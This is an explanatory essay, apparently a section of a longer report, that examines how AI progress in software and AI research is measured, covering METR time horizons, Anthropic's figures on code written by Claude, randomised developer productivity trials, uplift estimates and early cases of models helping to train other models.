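The share of a company's code written by AI can rise because AI writes more of the easy code. METR therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in the same month as Amodei's forecast. They assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about three seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format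 to another takes 56 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

The researchers then gave the same tasks to 13 models and fitted a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The time horizon is thus the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time is roughly five times shorter, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a horizon of one hour would then complete about 80 percent of twelve-minute tasks, a little over a third of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of ten-hour tasks.

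Even specialists describe the measure loosely. Clark writes of a rise in how long AI systems "can work independently", but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against that reading. A two-hour task is one that takes a skilled newcomer two hours, and an agent usually finishes it several times faster. People who know the code can be faster too. When Kwa and colleagues timed real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so a contractor's two-hour job might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier ones.

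| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

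The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, and the last comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, so the choice of period matters a great deal. The choice of tasks does too. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, mainly because of the new set.

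Forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she already thought this was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR's update put the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a full working week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). That is near the top of the range Cotra gave in January.

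These later readings are much less exact than the early ones. The hardest tasks in the set that METR used until then took people about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, so the set gave little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's number.

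A steady doubling of time horizons need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult AI systems find tasks of each length and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the apparent leap between GPT-4 and the first coding agents fell within the 2-to-30-minute range.

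The larger doubt concerns work that no program can score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also set more open-ended tasks for the November update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI had found. This gap counts against the extrapolations more than against METR's measurements, but it is a good reason not to read "a working week" as a week of a researcher's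 actual job.

### Where an observer could have drawn a line

The best candidate for a sudden change is early 2025, when agents began running the code they wrote. Until then, everything a model wrote had gone through a person before reaching the computer. Afterwards, the person might see only the finished change. But the agent product available then was a preview, and its model failed half the time at tasks of about an hour. Users gave agents more autonomy over the next several months, which is much closer to the gradual arrival that Christiano predicted than to a jump.

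Another possible threshold came around the end of 2025, when Claude Code was writing about 90 percent of its own code. These edits changed the software around the model but not the model's weights, although a tool that mostly rewrites itself sounds like what Yudkowsky described in 2001. Nolan's article reporting the figure was about the future of software jobs.

METR was looking in particular for danger from automated AI research, and it did not announce that any developer had crossed a threshold. In late 2025 it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for coding agents, and called it a "low-risk incremental improvement" with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* had likewise described progress as somewhat faster than before but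 without very large jumps. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was a real possibility.

Both judgements were reasonable on the evidence. But looking for jumps is unreliable because every doubling looks incremental beside the one before, and only about nine doublings separate GPT-4's few minutes from a working week.

Clark did look at the accumulated change, in a May 2026 essay that began "AI systems are about to start building themselves". He cited SWE-bench and METR's chart among his reasons, but even he put the event in the future. In September the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space wrote that OpenAI had clearly trained a model "capable of automating much of their own AI Engineering". It advised readers to be "far, far more unreasonable" in what they expected agents to do for them.

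## Anthropic's figures for code written by Claude

For most of 2025, the only public information about how much of Anthropic's code Claude wrote came from interviews with the company's executives. In June 2026, Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, which included Anthropic's measurement of that share. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

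The change therefore took about fifteen months. If Redwood Research was right that Claude wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code in October 2025, Claude began writing the majority around then, roughly eight months before the company published a measurement. Nobody outside Anthropic could have said exactly when this happened. The engineering figures in the June document are the fullest public record of a developer handing its programming over to its own model. The document also discusses Claude's ability to do research and the case for being able to pause AI development.

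### Which lines count

Merging adds a change to the code that the whole company uses. An engineer, or an agent working for one, proposes the change, and somebody checks it before it is merged. Much useful code is never merged. For example, a researcher might ask Claude for a script that draws one chart, run it once and delete it.

The measured 80 percent is lower than the "90% or more" that Anthropic's leaders had been giving in public, mostly because the two figures count different code. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the lower figure covers only lines merged to production that its records can trace to Claude. It considers the lower figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and because some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than being written by hand.

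A hypothetical example shows how much these choices can change Claude's share, even when the number of merged lines typed by engineers stays the same. Of 1,000 merged lines, Claude wrote 860, other tools generated 60, and engineers typed 80. The company's records credit Claude with only 820, so the published share is 82 percent. Correcting the records and excluding the other tools' lines raises the share to 91 percent (860 of 940). Also counting 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which Claude wrote 980, raises it to 95 percent.

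Redwood Research had proposed rules for the count in 2025. The count would exclude artificial training data and the code a model writes as practice during reinforcement learning, because employees don't do this sort of work. It would include extra programs that nobody would have bothered to write before, if they were of a kind that employees sometimes write. Redwood also asked Anthropic to publish the number somewhere more official than an interview and to specify how the company measured it. The June footnote partly does this, but Anthropic does not explain there how it traces a line to Claude, or who gets the credit when an engineer rewrites half of Claude's draft.

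The figures are for the company's codebase, not the model's weights, but headline writers were less careful about this distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the measure correctly in the article, but "its own code" sounds like a program rewriting itself. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude") has the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the leaders' higher estimate in its headline and separates the two figures in the text.

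### From eight times the code to forty-five

Anthropic also reported how much code each engineer merges, but the document is inconsistent. Anthropic writes in the opening that its engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025", but in the body that the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merges eight times as much per day as in 2024.

The increase cannot be exactly eightfold against both the 2024 level and the 2021–2025 average. Anthropic says the number of lines merged per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline and lowers the multiple. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times the 2024 level would be 6.7 times that average. The 2024 baseline is the better one to quote,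 and Anthropic has used it since.

The line on Anthropic's chart bends upwards in 2025, when Claude began to run the code it wrote, and again in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. The count is per engineer, so hiring alone does not explain the rise. It is also hard to attribute the rise to gradual improvement in the staff, because the line was flat for four years before the first bend.

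The next figures came in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it a week later. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

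Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so these numbers deserve more trust than a remark in an interview. But according to the cover page, no regulator has vouched for the filing's accuracy, and Anthropic had a reason to show investors fast progress. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

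The increase from eight times to 45 times in one quarter is more than fivefold, but it may partly reflect a change of measure. The June figure was for the typical engineer, while the later one is an average, which a few people can raise substantially. If nine engineers out of ten stayed at eight times the 2024 level and the tenth ran enough agents to reach 380 times, the average would be about 45. The June figure also counted merged code, whereas the filing refers to code contributed to the codebase, which may not be the same thing.

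Together, the share and volume figures suggest that people now type even less of the code than the published shares imply. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them without Claude. At eight times that volume, she merges 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent, the other 160 lines exceed her whole daily output in 2024. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be typing more of it than before. Either Claude's real share was nearer 88 percent, which would leave about 100 lines, or much of the remainder came from other tools, as the June footnote suggests. On the autumn figures, the remainder is a tenth of 4,500 lines, or 450, and Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent to reduce it to 100. This is only a rough check, because the periods and definitions do not match exactly.

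Anthropic also warned investors about its ability to measure the pace of its own progress. Europa Press reports that the relevant data reach the company late, so it may recognise a sharp acceleration only afterwards. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that this has already happened at least once.

### What a line count can and cannot show

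Anthropic cautioned that the 45-fold figure measures the volume of code and not an equal gain in productivity. TecStudio's article reports this caveat, though its headline says "productivity 45 times greater". In June, Anthropic had already called an eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

The number of lines in a program is a poor guide to what it does. The same job can take 50 lines or 500, and the shorter version is usually easier to maintain. An engineer who replaces 500 tangled lines with 100 clear ones improves the codebase but gets credit for less code than the colleague who wrote the original 500. A line count also gives equal weight to 100 lines of routine settings and 100 lines that fix a fault in a training run.

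The larger problem for any comparison with 2024 is that code now takes much less effort to write. People used to write programs only when they expected them to be worth the work. Now that a request takes a minute, they ask for many things that are worth only a minute of their time. For this reason, Redwood Research had guessed that productivity would less than double. It added that the share could be a particularly bad guide if staff were using Claude as much as possible to learn how to use it or to test the company's own product.

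One commenter on that post disagreed, arguing that developers at a good company answer for whatever they merge, so if AI wrote 90 percent of the merged code and productivity still did not double, the code must have become much worse. The commenter would have been surprised by less than a fourfold gain. But sound code can still be of little value. Redwood Research's example of work that people now do more of is building web pages for viewing experiment results. Such a page may work perfectly but save its users only ten minutes.

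Some of the extra work is valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in the company's programming interface a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or a little over a working day for each fix. Nobody was going to spend four years on this, so the company did not save four years of labour. It got more reliable software that it would otherwise have done without, and neither the number of lines of code nor the four-year estimate measures the value of that.

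Anthropic defends its figure by saying that it does not reward people for how many lines they write, so staff have no bonus to gain by padding their programs. But the company adds that they produce more code simply because they use AI to write more code, which does not show how much more work they get done.

The share of merged lines written by Claude is better evidence of delegation. Its rise from a few percent to more than 80 percent shows that engineers have handed over nearly all the typing, and they would hardly have continued if most of the results had been useless. Redwood Research accepted that this share has some predictive value and is easier to measure than the overall speed-up.

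To estimate productivity more directly, Anthropic polled 130 people from across its research teams in March 2026 about Mythos Preview, the model they were then using. They estimated how much they produced with it compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Because the question left out projects that people took on only because Claude made them easy, it avoided part of the problem of counting work that was done only because it took less effort.

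The gain was hard to estimate because each respondent had to imagine months of work without a tool they used every day. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than the fourfold estimate, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. If the fourfold estimate and the eightfold line count were both right, each piece of work would take about twice as many lines as before. That comparison is loose, since the poll covered research staff in March and the line count covered engineers over the following three months.

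### Whether the code works

Besides the volume of code, Anthropic tracked whether its staff's Claude Code sessions succeeded. It sorted the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. In open-ended tasks, the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded in 76 percent of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier.

A separate Claude model marked a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. That model might share the agent's blind spots, and users won't correct mistakes they fail to notice. Anthropic also cautions that the success rate can shift temporarily because people bring different work. These problems make the exact rate less certain, but a rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss because of them, especially as the company says its staff have been correcting Claude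 or taking over from it less and less for a year.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much the measured success rate depends on the definition of success. The study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and judged the outcome. The strictest category, verified success, also required hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved change that matched the task. Of the sessions that changed code and were run by people in software jobs, 34 percent reached verified success and 89 percent were at least a partial success. The true success rate probably lies between the two, since someone who gets a good answer and closes the window leaves no evidence.

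The study looked at Claude Code users in general, not Anthropic's engineers, so neither percentage can replace the 76 percent figure. It also covered who made the decisions, which code share doesn't measure. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what to write in them. Good and Bostrom would have cared more about the planning figure.

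Good code also has to be readable, so that another engineer can build on it. Anthropic writes that its staff do not fully agree on how Claude's code compares with human code here, but that many thought it was worse in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic states the parity as fact in a highlighted sentence that leaves out the disagreement, and The Decoder quoted that sentence.

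### Human review as the bottleneck

If Claude's code matches human code, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it. By June 2026, review was already slowing the company down, which Anthropic described as an example of Amdahl's law.

Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent 48 minutes of an eight-hour day reading colleagues' changes. At eight times the code and the same reading speed, she would need 6 hours 24 minutes a day, which leaves little time for anything else. At 45 times the code, she would need 36 hours a day. At that volume, an engineer could read everything as closely as before within an eight-hour day only if she had spent less than eleven minutes a day on review in 2024.

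Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had submitted 22 changes for merging in one day and 27 the day before, all of them written by Claude. A colleague who spent twenty minutes reviewing each change would have needed more than sixteen hours.

Anthropic responded by giving some of the reading to Claude, which now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. When the company ran this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. The existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But Anthropic presents them as the mistakes of its human engineers, so the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote, which is now most of what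 it reviews. The company also does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raised.

Other organisations have the same surplus of code. GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Its chief operating officer said the company was "pushing incredibly hard" to add capacity. A company can buy more servers to handle the extra commits, but it still needs people who know the code to read them carefully.

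That knowledge may also be getting scarcer. In a 2025 survey of Anthropic staff, one engineer said junior colleagues came to them with questions less often. The following spring, another employee described days when everything broke for no reason they could see, and said, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

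## METR's trials of developers working with and without AI

Anthropic discounted the fourfold gain that its research staff reported in March 2026, partly because of an experiment METR had published in July 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed experienced programmers on real tasks, allowing AI for some tasks and not for others. The programmers took longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them time.

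### Sixteen developers and a coin flip

Most earlier studies had found that AI made programmers more productive. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time they needed by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error. Other researchers had studied everyday work, but they counted lines of code or completed changes, which can both rise without anyone getting more done.

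Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code each and had strict standards for new code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use search engines on all tasks. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including the time spent making changes a reviewer asked for.

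The coin flip matters because if developers chose when to use AI, they would use it on the tasks that suit it, and a comparison would then mix up the effect of the tool with the differences between tasks. Developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work would take, so a study that counted lines might have reported a large gain.

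The developers completed 246 tasks. After adjusting for difficulty, the 136 tasks with AI allowed took 19 percent longer than those without it. (The raw averages differ by 34 percent, but the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts.) Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. That estimate implies an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was about 0.84. Outside economists and machine-learning specialists were further off, both forecasting savings of nearly 40 percent.

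The developers could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged the effect of the AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found support for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and AI did poorly in such large projects. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up what it produced. They were also too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it where it did not help.

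*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* describes the everyday problems of a participant who works on the LessWrong forum's code. The developer had lost time repeatedly correcting the same small coding style errors, and had only just discovered that Cursor could ring a bell when the AI finished. Across the group, waiting for AI took up only 4 percent of working time, and Becker and colleagues listed it among ten explanations they could neither confirm nor rule out.

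METR found evidence against the remaining six explanations. Developers whose editor was much like their usual one still slowed down by 24 percent, which counts against the obvious explanation that the software was unfamiliar. Cheating was also uncommon, with three cases in 54 recordings. All these comparisons rest on small subsets of the tasks. Random assignment makes the slowdown itself fairly convincing, but the explanations lack that support.

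The result is also specific to its setting. Becker and colleagues said it was consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and a researcher's quick experiment script is more like those than like a ten-year-old library. They had already seen agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the core of many fixes but leave out tests and documentation. That model's time horizon was about an hour, compared with roughly a working week for the best models of November 2026, so the 19 percent figure is poor evidence about current agents. The misjudgement may have persisted more than the slowdown, since it concerns people's sense of their own work. However, fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before, and experience could make them better judges.

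### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they distrusted them.

| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent uplift |
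|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19 percent longer | 2 to 39 percent longer | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18 percent shorter | 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4 percent shorter | 15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who took part told METR that they were holding back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

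Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. If she submits only the first eight, the trial shows no uplift. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts her total from 56 hours to 20, a 2.8-fold uplift. That figure overstates the benefit if she would never have spent 20 hours on either of the last two.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some people who would have accepted random assignment at the old rate. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble estimating how long each task took, and one participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. The trial provided only weak evidence of the size of that increase.

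One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for further training of a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or to Fable 5, a later Claude model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus users got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the gain from one model over another, so the uplift over working without AI remains unknown. The task also had a clear measure of success, which many research questions lack.

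### Polls, transcripts and company records

Surveys cost less than trials, and nobody declines one to avoid working without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work, which people easily confuse. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the value question.

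Even the lower answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who presumably knew the 2025 result best, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Respondents also recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, the middle of the period in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. However, the survey respondents were mostly different people from the trial's developers and did different work.

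Records of people's work avoid some of this guesswork. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The method covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude, so it has the opposite bias to the second trial, which lost many of those tasks.

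In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used activity records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the output of finished software rose by less. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. An engineer's accurate report of her own speedup can therefore overstate her company's gain.

Whether a safety rule based on uplift applies can depend on how uplift is measured. One of the survey's median answers was exactly 2, so by that measure a rule triggered when AI doubled people's output would have applied by March 2026. Based on METR's trial of a few months earlier, the trigger would still have been a long way off. The survey probably overestimated uplift, and the trial probably underestimated it.

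Anthropic had already used a staff survey in this way, as part of its February 2026 case that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the case and considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion about risk, but on other evidence. The later poll of 130 people dealt with the sample size, but a larger sample cannot remove an error that most respondents share. METR recommends asking about value, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work.

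### Estimates of uplift inside Anthropic

METR has not run a randomised trial on a leading developer's research staff. Kwa (2026) instead tried to work out their uplift from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, his simplest model gives

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Under Amdahl's law, if each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, instant coding could at most double the amount of research, and the amount of code would double with it. Kwa argues that an eightfold rise in code rules out that assumption. Researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, for instance by trying more ideas instead of thinking longer about which to try.

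The uplift is between 2.7 and 3.1 however easily researchers can make that exchange. If it is difficult, coding must have become about 23 times faster to produce so much code, and researchers now spend 17 percent of their time on it. If it is very easy, coding is only 4.2 times faster and takes up nearly all of their time.

Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten of the developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to about 2. Kwa settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. Redwood Research also thought a true fourfold gain very unlikely.

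METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that employees said in informal polls that October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Most of the METR team judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

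The gap between 12 and 2 arises at least partly because the two numbers measure different things, rather than from exaggeration. By the formula in Redwood Research's blog post, if staff worked twelve times as fast with no extra computing power, research would speed up about fourfold and overall AI progress about threefold. METR's figure also doesn't compare working with AI to working without it, because employees were already using AI during the earlier period.

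METR relied partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to stop the pace rising further over the next year.

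The 80 percent figure bears most directly on whether AI is speeding up AI development, and outsiders can do little to check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

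## Models that helped to train or speed up other models

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers a whole company's work, and most of the evidence behind it is secret. Several narrower cases require less guesswork, because a named AI system did a specific task on a particular model, or on the code that trains or runs one. The earliest dates from 2016, and journalists already described it as AI that makes AI.

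These cases also allow a stricter test than code share or uplift. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) points out that repeated optimisation is not by itself recursive improvement. Improvement is recursive only if the improved system then does the next round of work, and does it better.

### Google's architecture search and AlphaEvolve

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. People used to find good architectures by trial and error. In November 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published neural architecture search, in which one network, the controller, writes out an architecture for another. A program trains the new network to recognise images, measures its accuracy and feeds the score back to the controller, which gradually learns to propose better architectures. Zoph and Le tried 12,800 architectures,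 using 800 chips at a time. The best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent, 0.09 percentage points below the best comparable human design.

In January 2017 MIT Technology Review reported on this kind of work under the headline "AI Software Learns to Make AI Software". That May, Sundar Pichai presented it at Google's developer conference under the name AutoML.

The process stopped there because a network that recognises images cannot design another network. The controller improved with practice, but only through a learning rule that Zoph and Le had written and that the search did not change. People also chose the task, the building blocks and the score. Thomas Dietterich had listed this kind of automated algorithm design in 2015 as already demonstrated and not dangerous.

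AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better versions of a program. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a second program that scores each version. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better versions so far into a prompt, along with their scores, and Google's Gemini models propose changes. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The scoring program then runs the new versions, and AlphaEvolve keeps the promising ones for later prompts.

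DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small program that performs one kind of calculation on a chip. This one multiplies grids of numbers too large for the chip's fastest memory, so it has to cut them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grid. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for choosing the tiles. The engineers collected grid shapes from real use and held back half to test the rule. The kernel became 23 percent faster and Gemini's total training time fell by about 1 percent, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?").

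The two figures differ so much because of Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs about 19 percent less time. If that cut total training time by 1 percent, the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the total, so even an instantaneous kernel would have saved only about 5 percent. The saving in engineers' time was larger. DeepMind said the search took days, while its experts would have needed months.

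AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in principle a Gemini that is easier to train leads to a better AlphaEvolve. DeepMind called such gains moderate and said that a round of this feedback took months. A 1 percent saving ends a 100-day training run one day early, but the resulting model is no better at programming. In 2022 an AI system found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls a minor example of partly automated AI research in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AlphaEvolve's kernel was more useful in practice, but it was only a small step towards a closed loop in which AI systems improve their successors.

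### GPT-5.3-Codex and its early versions

OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI meant that its staff had used early versions of the model while still training and preparing the final one, to find faults in the training run, manage the deployment and interpret test results. Engineers also used Codex to find bugs in the software through which the model works on users' projects.

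People decided what to train and how. OpenAI didn't say how much time the model's help saved overall, so "instrumental" could mean that the model would otherwise have been days or several months late. An early version did help to produce a better one, which Google's image networks never did. Only OpenAI could have measured whether the finished model then did the same job better for its successor.

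### GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna

In July 2026, when OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, it said that Sol, the most capable of them, had run the post-training of Luna, the cheapest. Luna had already finished pre-training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol what the company called a "fairly under-specified prompt". It told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and verify that everything was running correctly. According to OpenAI, Sol did all of this on its own. Kathy Shi, an OpenAI researcher, said at the launch presentation that a team of senior researchers might previously have worked on such a job.

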